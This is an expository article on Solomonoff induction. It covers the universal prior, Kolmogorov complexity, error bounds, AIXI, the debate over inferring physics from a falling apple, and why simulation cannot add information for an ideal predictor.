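# Solomonoff induction and how bounded learners approximate it

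## What is Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given a sequence of observations written as bits, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It does this by weighing all the hypotheses that a computer program can express. Hypotheses with shorter programs start with more weight, and those that fit the observations badly lose weight as more observations arrive. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published the theory in the early 1960s. He meant it as a general account of inductive reasoning, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

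Solomonoff's predictor needs unlimited computation, so no computer can run it. It serves as an ideal to compare with bounded learners, which are people, animals and running programs with finite time and memory. For example, the ideal predictor gains nothing from working through cases it has made up itself, but bounded learners often improve this way, as chess players do when they play out positions alone.

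### Predicting the next bit

At each step, the predictor has seen a finite string of bits, x, and must give the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1. The next bit is then added to x, and the task repeats. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats this as the basic learning problem and notes that it is very general, to the extent that other learning problems can be recoded into it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this can be done for classification (sorting items into classes) and regression (estimating a quantity from data).

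Suppose the first sixteen bits of a sequence are 0101010101010101. Most people would bet that the next bit is 0. A fair coin could also have produced this string, as could a process that alternates for sixteen bits and then prints ones forever. Any predictor therefore needs a rule, fixed before the data arrive, for how much weight to give each possibility. Solomonoff induction defines that rule using programs.

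A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple kind of machine, with a tape for memory and a table of rules, that can apparently do anything a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other such machine when given a description of it. An ordinary computer would be universal if its memory could be extended without limit. Choosing one universal machine, U, fixes the language in which program length is measured. Different choices of U give somewhat different lengths, and so somewhat different predictions.

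A computable hypothesis is one that a program can specify completely. If the hypothesis is deterministic, the program prints a sequence, such as 01 repeated forever. If it is probabilistic, the program computes, for every finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), because every sequence that begins with x continues with 0 or 1. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, for example, every string of n bits has probability 2^-n. A deterministic hypothesis is the special case in which a single sequence has probability 1.

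Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this leaves out very little, because the models of science consist of precise rules that a machine could follow, given a source of random bits where quantum mechanics requires one. Sterkenburg is more cautious. He points out that it is itself an assumption about the world that nature only produces computable patterns, and that this assumption is hard to evaluate.

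### Prior, posterior and mixture

A hypothesis's prior is its weight before any data arrive, and its posterior is its weight afterward. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescaling all the weights so that they sum to one. The same update can be done one bit at a time, using the probability that the hypothesis assigned to each new bit. A deterministic hypothesis that gets one bit wrong therefore drops to zero weight permanently, while a probabilistic hypothesis keeps some weight as long as it assigned the observed bit a nonzero probability.

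Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, each in proportion to its current weight. This weighted average is called a mixture. It doesn't select a single hypothesis, but in practice a few with large weights soon determine most of the prediction.

Bayes' rule does not supply the priors. On what Sterkenburg calls the establishment view among Bayesians, rationality requires only that beliefs be coherent and change by the rule, which leaves the choice of priors open. The obvious neutral choice, equal weight for every hypothesis, does not work when there are infinitely many hypotheses, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Solomonoff proposed setting the weights by the length of programs.

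The measure of length that the proposal relies on is Kolmogorov complexity, K, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. For a string x,

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x.

A string of a thousand nines has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A thousand digits drawn at random almost certainly have a complexity close to their own length, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains them all. Similarly, the complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as an extra input. If x consists of many copies of a long, irregular string y, then K(x) is large but K(x | y) is small.

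The prior weight of a hypothesis ν is then 2^-K(ν), so each additional bit in the length of its shortest program halves the weight. The weights sum to no more than one because K is defined using a code in which no program is the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter present this prior as a reconciliation of two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, since every computable hypothesis has some weight above zero, and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest, since simpler hypotheses get more weight.

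Predictors in this literature are usually scored by log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came, its loss is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A prediction of one half loses one bit whichever bit comes. If the predictor gave the bit that came a probability of 1, the loss is zero; at 1/1024 it is ten bits, and at zero it is infinite. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add, so the total loss over a string x is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. Predicting the bits with low total loss is therefore the same as giving the whole string high probability.

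### The universal prior

A second way to define the same predictor is to feed coin tosses to a universal monotone machine. Such a machine reads its input and prints its output one bit at a time, and it can never take back a bit it has printed. Most sequences of tosses will be useless as programs, but occasionally one will work. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

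The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^-n. So

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the program no longer produces x if any bits are cut from its end. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program many times, once for each string of unused bits added to its end.

This construction favors short programs without an explicit rule about simplicity. All programs of the same length get the same probability, as Rathmanner and Hutter stress, and the preference for short ones follows from counting input strings. Consider all input strings of some large length ℓ, each with probability 2^-ℓ. A program of n bits is the beginning of 2^(ℓ−n) of them, and together these have probability 2^-n. Random input is therefore more likely to begin with a given short program than with a given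 long one.

Prediction is then a ratio. The probability that the next bit after x is 0 is

M(x0) / M(x),

and the same formula with any longer string in place of the 0 gives the probability of that continuation. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, explain the theory from this formula, which is cleaner than the versions Solomonoff first wrote down.

Solomonoff's 1960 report began with a simpler rule, which gives a string the probability 2^-n if its shortest description has n bits. Gács and Vitányi list three problems with this rule. It yields only powers of two, so it could never assign a probability of 0.9. It also ignores every explanation except the one with the shortest description. And if every n-bit string counts as a description with weight 2^-n, the weights of all strings add up to infinity. Summing over the minimal programs of a monotone machine solves all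 three problems. The shortest program still matters a great deal because it contributes the largest term. If it has k bits, then −log M(x) is at most k and at least about k − 2 log k.

Unlike an ordinary probability distribution, M can assign probabilities to the next bit being 0 or 1 that sum to less than one. This is because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit, so their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure.

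The leak bothered Solomonoff, and he argued about it for years with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay. His own formula divides by M(x0) + M(x1), so that the two predictions sum to one again. *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, a lecture he gave late in his career, still uses this formula. Most later authors leave M as it is because, with the correction, they would lose a useful mathematical property. Without it, one can approach the value of M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

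### The same object as a mixture

The two routes lead to the same place. Instead of adding up programs that print x, one can add up hypotheses, each with its weight:

M(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν in a suitable class.

No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, because it would have to determine in advance which programs go on producing output for ever. Levin therefore widened the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stall. The probabilities that a hypothesis in this class gives to the possible next symbols can sum to less than one, as M's can, and a program can approximate each hypothesis from below. A program can also list the whole class, which includes M.

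Sterkenburg gives the equivalence of the two forms as a theorem. Varying the universal machine in the first form produces exactly the same set of functions as varying the weights in the second, provided the weights are computable. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the mixture with weights 2^-K(ν) agrees with M up to a constant factor.

The sum over programs covers hypotheses about chance, even though each program prints one fixed output, because a program can include the random bits that determine its outcome. For example, a program can start with a short instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output. Since the input is random, the output is a series of fair coin tosses. A more complex instruction could turn the input bits into tosses of a biased coin, or into weather that follows some statistical law. The instruction at the start is the hypothesis, and the bits after it determine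 which of the hypothesis's possible outcomes occurs.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of sixteen alternating bits, we can simplify the arithmetic by assuming that only three hypotheses exist. Their lengths here are invented, but the order is reasonable. "Fair coin" takes 5 bits to state, "repeat 01" takes 10, and "repeat 01 eight times, then ones" takes 20, since it has to include the number eight and a second instruction.

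| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of the 16 bits | Weight after 16 bits | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 2^-10 | 1 | 2^-10 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 2^-5 | 2^-16 | 2^-21 | 1/2 |
| Repeat 01 eight times, then ones | 2^-20 | 1 | 2^-20 | 0 |

In units of 2^-21, the three final weights are 2048, 1 and 2, and their total is 2051. All of the first weight and half of the second favour a 0, which adds up to 2048.5. The mixture therefore predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability 2048.5/2051, or about 0.9988. The weights didn't need to be rescaled first, because any common factor cancels in the ratio.

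Both forms of M give the coin the same weight, 2^-21. In the mixture, this is a prior of 2^-5 times a probability of 2^-16. In the sum over programs, it is the weight of a single 21-bit program, which consists of the five-bit instruction to copy and the sixteen bits to be copied.

Before the first bit, the coin has 32 times the weight of "repeat 01". Each bit that fits the alternating pattern halves the coin's weight and leaves the other two weights unchanged. After five bits, the coin and "repeat 01" have equal weight, and the mixture gives a probability of about 0.75 that the pattern will continue. Eleven bits later, the coin has only about a two-thousandth of the weight of "repeat 01". The third hypothesis has also fitted every bit perfectly, so the data so far cannot distinguish it from "repeat 01". Its weight is 1024 times smaller only because it is ten bits longer.

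If the seventeenth bit is a 0, the mixture incurs a log loss of less than 0.002 bits and the third hypothesis is ruled out. If it is a 1, the mixture incurs a loss of about 9.7 bits and "repeat 01" is ruled out. The coin's weight has then halved once more, to 2^-22, and the third hypothesis has four times that weight, so the mixture now gives a probability of 0.9 to another 1. One unexpected bit is enough to reverse the prediction because the hypothesis that predicted it was in the mixture from the beginning, at a low weight.

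The real M contains infinitely many hypotheses besides these three, including one for every other point where the alternation might stop. Each of those has to specify the stopping point, which makes it longer.

### History

One root of the idea dates to the summer of 1956, when Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi recount his exchange there with the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought that one could state every mathematical problem as finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff suggested continuing a sequence as a counterexample. The discussion ended with McCarthy's reply that if one saw a machine print the first part of a sequence and then carry on, one might well accept what followed as a reasonable extrapolation.

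Solomonoff had also attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses in Chicago, and his 1960 report cited only Carnap's attempt to derive probabilities from logic. He gave a fuller statement of his theory in a two-part article in 1964. Its abstract describes several models of induction, one of which sets the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. "Few rigorous results are presented," Solomonoff (1964) wrote in the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. Around 1970, Levin, then a young student of Kolmogorov's in Moscow, made the theory rigorous by introducing monotone machines and semimeasures. Gács and Vitányi report that he did so for his own work on complexity and randomness, and that he found Solomonoff's informal papers hard to digest.

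Kolmogorov arrived at the notion of complexity independently and published it in 1965. He wanted to define randomness, and called a string random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. When he learned of Solomonoff's work, he acknowledged it and made it known in the Soviet Union, where for years it had more readers than in the United States. Gregory Chaitin, the third inventor, gave his own definition in 1969. The quantity came to be named after Kolmogorov. For Solomonoff it was only a step toward a prior, or a "side product" of his approach to induction, as Vitányi puts it in *A General System for Machine Learning*. Solomonoff was puzzled that Kolmogorov, of all people, had not thought of using complexity for prediction. When he asked Levin about this, Levin suggested that induction had not been a mathematical problem at that time.

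### From prediction to action: AIXI

Solomonoff induction makes predictions but does not choose actions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that adds planning to the predictor. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. As before, each program has a weight of 2 to the minus its length, and only programs that reproduce the whole history so far stay in the sum. For each available action, AIXI calculates the expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, averaging over the remaining programs and assuming that it will choose later actions in the same way. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. No computer can carry out AIXI either, because this calculation includes the sum over programs.

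## How much does the ideal predictor learn from its data?

The main theorem about Solomonoff induction bounds its prediction error. If a program can compute the probabilities with which a source produces the data, the ideal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones, and its total squared error is finite. The bound on this total depends on the source only through its Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem dates from 1978, and Solomonoff restated it thirty years later in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. The proof below follows Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, which works with binary sequences.

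### Dominance

Suppose that μ is the true source. It is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, where it has weight 2^-K(μ). No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for μ:

M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) · μ(x), for every string x.

Mathematicians call this property dominance. The coin-tossing definition of M has it too, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine but not on x. Taking logarithms gives a statement about log loss:

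−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is M's total log loss over x. The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that knows μ from the start, which Hutter calls an informed predictor. Not knowing μ therefore adds at most K(μ) bits to M's total loss, however long x is.

In the earlier example with three hypotheses, "repeat 01" began with about one thirty-third of the total weight. Since log₂ 33 is about 5.04, the mixture can lose at most about 5.04 bits on an alternating sequence of any length. By the sixteenth bit of the sequence, it has lost all but about 0.002 bits of that maximum.

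The argument requires only that μ have positive weight. If that weight is w instead of 2^-K(μ), the extra loss is at most −log₂ w. Sterkenburg concludes that the predictor is reliable because of dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. The preference does affect the bound, which is small for sources with short programs and large for the rest.

### From log loss to squared error

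The inequality holds for every string, so it also holds on average over strings of length n drawn from μ. The average of log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) over these strings is the KL divergence. This is the expected extra log loss from predicting with M instead of μ, and it can't exceed K(μ).

Log losses add across bits, so the KL divergence over n bits is the sum of the expected extra losses on the n predictions. None of these losses is negative, and their sum stays below K(μ) for every n.

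It remains to relate the extra loss at one step to the error in the probability. Let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and z the probability that M gives it. The expected extra loss at that step is

y · log₂(y/z) + (1 − y) · log₂((1 − y)/(1 − z)) bits,

and a standard inequality says that this is at least (2/ln 2) · (y − z)². For example, if y is 0.5 and z is 0.6, the extra loss is about 0.0295 bits and the inequality guarantees 0.0289. Adding up all the steps gives the theorem:

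the expected sum of (y − z)² over all steps ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2.

Hutter's proof uses Solomonoff's corrected form of M, in which the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one. The correction never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds. In some statements of the theorem, the right-hand side is K(μ) · ln 2, twice the value given here, because the squared error is summed over both possible symbols. The examples below leave out the fixed number of bits that the constant factor in dominance adds to K(μ).

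### A source of 1,000 bits

If the shortest program for a source is 1,000 bits long, about the size of a line and a half of typed text, the predictor's expected total squared error over an infinite sequence of predictions is at most 1,000 × 0.693/2, or about 347.

A step on which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such steps is less than about 34,700. The same calculation gives fewer than 1,400 expected steps with an error above 0.5, and fewer than 3.5 million with an error above 0.01. If 34,700 predictions were off by more than 0.1, they would make up 3.5 percent of the first million predictions, or about one in 29,000 of the first billion.

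If the source is deterministic, the log-loss bound gives a stronger result. The informed predictor loses nothing, so M loses at most 1,000 bits in total. Whenever M gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) points out that no predictor could do much better on binary data in general, because each observation reveals at most one bit about the source.

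All these figures are for the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that a close approximation to it can do far worse on sources with low prior weight.

### When the errors fall

The theorem limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur. For a simple class of sources, such as coins of unknown bias, statisticians can say how large an estimate's error will be after n observations, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. According to Chernov and colleagues, M is too general for any useful statement of this kind about a particular step.

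A source might print zeros for the first 10^100 steps and then a fixed, irregular string of 900 bits. A short program can count to 10^100, so the complexity of the source is not much more than 900 bits. M will soon predict the zeros with near certainty, but when the irregular string begins, it may make hundreds of errors in a row. The bound allows this because it limits M's total error, and M has made very little error before the change.

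Solomonoff gives a less artificial example. Suppose someone asks a system questions about algebra until it rarely makes a mistake, and then switches to linguistics. A source that can answer both has a much longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so the error bound is larger and allows large errors in the new subject.

Solomonoff also infers from the finite total that the errors on individual bits must fall faster than 1/n, which is true of most steps but not all. Rathmanner and Hutter state more carefully that, in the deterministic case, one minus the probability M assigns to the correct symbol is below 1/t at step t, except on a vanishing fraction of steps.

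Chernov and colleagues address the more practical question of how much error remains after M has processed some data x. Their bound replaces K(μ) with the conditional complexity K(μ | x), which shrinks as x reveals more about the source. It also adds a term for the complexity of the length of x, to cover the possibility that the data so far were atypical.

One example of the gain is a source that shows the same picture forever. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of color per pixel can have a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the original theorem allows errors on that scale. Any sensible predictor would expect a repeat after seeing a few identical pictures, and the new bound confirms that M does. A program that already has the first picture as input needs only a short instruction to repeat it, so the total error here is at most a small constant.

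Convergence also has exceptions, but it occurs with probability 1, so the sequences on which it fails have a combined probability of zero. Chernov and colleagues note that some of these sequences pass every computable test of randomness, yet M's predictions on them keep oscillating around the true values.

### Patterns, noise and unvisited branches

The theorem covers every computable regularity, however long a computer would need to find it. The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, but a short program prints them, so M soon predicts them almost perfectly. M does the same with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no fast test can distinguish from coin flips.

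Noise, however, has no pattern to learn. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, even a predictor that knows the bias loses about 0.47 bits per toss on average, or about 469,000 bits over a million tosses. M loses at most K(μ) more bits in total. It learns the bias, but it can't predict individual tosses any better than a predictor that already knows the bias.

Hutter's own theorem makes the comparison in terms of wrong guesses. He considers predictors that guess at random, choosing each symbol as often as their probabilities indicate. An informed predictor that guesses heads nine times in ten will be wrong on 18 percent of tosses, or 180,000 in a million. If E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors, the difference between it and M is at most

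K(μ) · ln 2 + √(2 · E · K(μ) · ln 2).

If the coin takes 20 bits to describe, M makes at most about 2,250 more errors than the informed predictor. Hutter needed this result to rule out the possibility that M makes infinitely many errors where the informed predictor makes finitely many. The squared-error bound alone does not rule this out, because the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum even though their squares have a finite one.

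The theorem also doesn't limit M's errors after histories that never occur, because its sum weights each squared error by the probability that the source produces the history before it. If the source never prints two ones in a row, an error in M's prediction after 11 adds nothing to the sum. If a history has one chance in a million of occurring, an error of 0.5 after it adds only 0.00000025 to the expected total. From a record of chess games that all start with the same move, M would learn to predict such games, but the theorem guarantees nothing about games that start differently. Depending on the prior, M might still predict those well, because a short program for the recorded games could contain the rules of chess.

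For the same reason, M may never identify the program that generates the data. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything observed, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors, so the ratio between the weights never changes.

### If the source is not computable

The proof starts from a mixture that contains μ, so it assumes that a program can compute the source's probabilities. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions of statisticians.

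One part of the result, the log-loss inequality, does not need this assumption. It holds for every string, whatever its source, and with any computable predictor ν in place of μ. If a weather forecaster uses a 5,000-bit program, M's total log loss over any weather record will exceed the forecaster's by at most about 5,000 bits, even if no program could generate the weather. M may still do badly if every computable predictor does badly.

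Sterkenburg warns that the mixture can fail to converge to the correct predictions on a sequence even when some predictor in the pool does. A bound on the mixture's extra loss does not rule this out.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The theorem shows that M learns a simple source with little total prediction error. It is less clear what M could learn about the physical world from a small amount of data. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong claim about this in a short story and essay, and people have argued about the claim since.

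In the story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends Earth one bit per second. The bits form a series of grids of 4,194,304 bits each, about half a megabyte. The average IQ in this world is 140, and its scientists have ten years to study each grid before the next one arrives. They work out that the grids show objects moving in a space with more dimensions than ours, and eventually infer its physics.

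Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher. It might even guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit, which is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he says that Solomonoff induction, which defines the limit, is far beyond anything the scientists in his story achieve.

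In April 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied on the online forum LessWrong with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple? An investigation*. titotal reads the passage as a claim that three frames would make Newtonian gravity one of the most probable hypotheses, and that an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. On that reading, titotal argues, the passage is wrong or at least misleading.

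The dispute involves three separate questions: how many bits of information the frames contain, how many different laws fit them, and how much of the answer comes from the prior.

The number of bits is not the obstacle. An uncompressed color frame of 512 by 512 pixels has 6.3 million bits, more than a whole grid in the story, and three frames have about 19 million. The equations of general relativity fill a few lines in a textbook. To predict pixels, a hypothesis in the mixture must also specify the camera, the light and the apple. These probably take far more bits than the law, but three frames still leave plenty of room for them.

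However, most of those bits may carry no information about gravity. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis reaches half of the total weight only once its log loss is K − 1 bits lower than the mixture's, where K is its own complexity. Pixels that all the leading hypotheses predict equally well do not help it get there. titotal grants that the first frames would be very informative. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple could reveal a solid three-dimensional object, and a third could show that its speed changes. After that the returns fall quickly, since frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

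Even the modest version of Yudkowsky's claim has this problem. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later LessWrong post, includes a summary in which one or two frames are enough for something like Galileo's law, that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. Two frames show only one change of position. Measuring acceleration from positions takes three frames, and checking that it is constant takes a fourth. With only one or two frames, information about the acceleration has to come from other details in the picture or from the prior.

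Titotal's case is strongest on the second question, about rival laws. A steady downward acceleration fits Newtonian gravity, but it also fits a camera on an accelerating spaceship, a ground that pulls on everything with a constant force, or a world where objects simply speed up unless something stops them. If masses do attract each other, the force could fall off with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all, because the apple's distance from the center of the Earth hardly changes as it falls. The grass doesn't help either, because its shape depends on its density and stiffness as well as its weight, and the picture supplies none of these separately.

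Seeing two apples fall side by side would, if anything, count against Newton's law of gravitation, since they don't visibly approach each other. titotal calculates the attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart at about 2 × 10^-12 newtons. That force would move them around a nanometer in ten seconds, which no webcam could detect. titotal gives a distance of about one ångström, roughly ten times too small, because the calculation does not divide the force by the apple's mass. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory only by using heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. The early evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight passing close to the sun.

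The scientists in Yudkowsky's story face the same difficulty. After the first grid they have two leading theories, and in ten years of thought they cannot decide between them. When the second grid arrives, they can decide within 128 bits, because it shows something that only one of the theories allows.

When two laws predict the same frames, the prior alone determines their relative weights. Suppose that general relativity and Newtonian gravity predict the same pixels, and that the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer. Its weight is then 2^-100 times that of the Newtonian program, both before the first frame and after the thousandth. If it is shorter, it has the greater weight from the start. Which program is shorter depends partly on the choice of universal machine.

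This makes one reading of Yudkowsky's claim true but trivial. M includes general relativity as a hypothesis before it receives a picture of an apple, because it gives every computable law some weight before any data arrive. The more interesting reading is that the picture favors the true laws of physics indirectly. Apples and grass are complicated, and perhaps the shortest program that prints a picture of them runs a universe with simple laws until they evolve. Yudkowsky describes the ideal roughly as a search through all universes with simple physics for those that contain the observation.

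titotal's answer is that the two pictures in the reply were computer graphics. The apple came from an animation and the grass from a modeling project, and neither program contained Newtonian gravity or general relativity. This proves that pictures of apples do not require those laws. It doesn't settle which explanation M would prefer, because a graphics program has to spell out the shape and color of the apple, and that takes bits too. M would compare the length of such a program with that of a simple universe plus directions for finding the apple in it. Nobody knows either length.

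## Why does simulation tell the ideal predictor nothing new?

The scientists in Yudkowsky's story could not settle on a theory by thought alone and had to wait for more data. The ideal predictor is a more extreme case, because nothing it does between observations changes its probabilities, whether it runs simulations, replays old data or imagines experiments. The proof requires a few lines of probability theory and one strong assumption about computation.

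### The argument

Let W be anything about the world that the predictor is unsure of, such as which source generates the data or what the next bit will be. Let H be the observations so far, and D the result of a simulation.

First, the choice of universal machine sets the prior, and the prior and H together determine the posterior, P(W | H). The predictor has this number before it simulates anything.

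Second, the simulation's only inputs are H and some random bits R that the predictor generates internally. So D = f(H, R) for some computable function f, and R is independent of both the world and the observations.

Third, it follows that once H is known, D is equally probable whatever W is. In symbols, P(D | H, W) = P(D | H). Bayes' rule for an update on D is

P(W | H, D) = P(W | H) · P(D | H, W) / P(D | H).

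The last two terms cancel, which leaves P(W | H, D) = P(W | H). If the simulation uses no random bits, H determines D, so both terms equal 1 and the result is the same. A real observation is different because some hypotheses make it more probable than others do.

### A thousand imaginary tosses

Suppose a learner wants to know a coin's bias, the probability θ that it lands heads. The learner starts by treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then tosses the coin ten times and sees seven heads. Bayes' rule turns this flat prior into a Beta(8, 4) distribution, where 8 is the number of heads plus one and 4 is the number of tails plus one. The distribution has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.13.

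Now the learner simulates a toss, with a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose it gets heads and counts this as a real result. Its estimate rises to 9/13, or about 0.69, and it uses the new figure to simulate the next toss. After 1,000 simulated tosses, its distribution is as narrow as it would be after 1,010 real ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.015.

Meanwhile, the mean has shifted. Each simulated result makes the same result more likely on later tosses, so chance results early on have a lasting effect. If the learner repeated the simulation many times, the final means would average 2/3, but their spread would be about 0.13, the same as the original uncertainty. The procedure is equivalent to drawing one value of θ at random from the Beta(8, 4) distribution and tossing a coin with that bias 1,000 times, so the learner has precisely estimated the bias of a coin it made up.

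If Beta(8, 4) fairly summarized the evidence, the original estimate had a typical error of 0.13, which matched the error the learner reported. The final estimate has a typical error of about 0.18, because random variation in the simulation adds to the uncertainty about the real coin, yet the learner now reports an error of 0.015. A 95 percent interval based on that figure would contain the real bias only about one time in eight.

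The learner's mistake is to treat a simulated head as evidence about θ. A real toss lands heads with probability θ, so a head favors high values of θ. The first simulated toss lands heads with probability 2/3 whatever θ is, so it favors no value over another. The probability of heads on each later simulated toss, given the ones before it, doesn't depend on θ either, so the correct distribution after 1,000 simulated tosses is still Beta(8, 4).

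Simulating every toss with a fixed probability of 2/3 would not fix this. The mean would stay close to 2/3, but the reported standard deviation would still fall to about 0.015, so the learner would treat a rough guess as nearly certain. Machine-learning researchers study a related failure, called model collapse, in models trained on the output of earlier models.

The ideal predictor avoids the mistake only if its input contains nothing but observations. The formula for M treats every bit of x as data from the source, so if someone added simulated bits to x without marking them, M would learn from them too.

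### Conservation of information

Information theory has a general version of this result. The mutual information I(W; H) is the average reduction in log loss on W that comes from knowing H. The data processing inequality applies whenever D depends on W only through H, as it does here:

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; H).

Processing cannot add information about W, so H and D together contain exactly as much information about W as H alone.

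Someone who never saw the ten real tosses could still learn something about the coin from the simulated tosses in D, because their frequency of heads reflects the real results. The learner gains nothing from D because it already has H.

Mutual information in this sense is an average over a probability distribution. Kolmogorov complexity gives a similar bound for individual strings. For any computable function f,

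K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where the constant c depends on neither x nor f. To see why, take the shortest program for f and the shortest program for x, and join them behind a fixed instruction to apply the first to the output of the second. The programs need no marker between them because K counts only self-delimiting programs, which Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explain in detail. If x has a complexity of 1,000 bits and f has a complexity of 500, the simulation might print a trillion bits, but the complexity of its output is at most about 1,500 bits.

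Random bits can get around this bound, since a simulator that copies them into its output can print a very complex string. But this complexity has nothing to do with the world. The relevant quantity is the algorithmic mutual information between two strings,

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It measures how many bits one saves by describing the strings together. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), Levin proved that computable processing of x cannot increase its information about y by more than a constant, which depends on the processing but not on the strings. "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime," he wrote.

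To apply this to prediction, let x be the observations and y the data still to come. Levin's law also covers randomized processing, with rare exceptions. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004) puts the probability of gaining d bits on the order of 2^-d. Such gains are lucky guesses: twenty random bits will match the next twenty bits of data about once in a million tries, and the predictor can't tell which try matched until the data arrive.

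Simulating every possibility doesn't help either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, including a book of data that nobody has observed yet, but directions to that book would generally be as long as its text.

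They also consider whether simulation could help design a better predictor than the ideal one. They prove that a rival's advantage in total log loss is at most the information that the rival's code contains about the data, up to a constant. They then suppose that an r-bit program with access to unlimited random bits writes that code. On average, the code contains no more information about the data than the program did, which is at most about r bits. A short design program therefore can't produce a much better predictor except by luck.

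### What evidence is worth

If a simulation leaves the probabilities unchanged, it should not improve decisions that depend on them. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that makes this precise. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history.

Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse could calculate its chances from the name of the jockey alone, or from that and many other facts. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both calculations are correct, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the one with more evidence. Good replied that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a rational decision, and often raises it.

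Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the rival hypotheses, and let u(a, w) be the utility of act a if w is true. Choosing immediately has an expected utility of

V₀ = the maximum over acts a of Σ_w P(w) · u(a, w).

Suppose the agent can first make a free observation with possible results d, and then choose the best act for the result it gets. The expected utility is then

V₁ = Σ_d [the maximum over acts a of Σ_w P(w) · P(d | w) · u(a, w)].

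V₁ can't be less than V₀, because the agent could ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. V₁ is greater unless a single act is best after every possible result.

For a simulated result, P(d | w) is the same under every hypothesis w, so it multiplies the utility of every act by the same factor. The best act before the simulation is therefore still the best one afterward. Since the probabilities of the results add up to one, V₁ equals V₀. The simulation is worth exactly zero, or less than zero if running it uses any resources.

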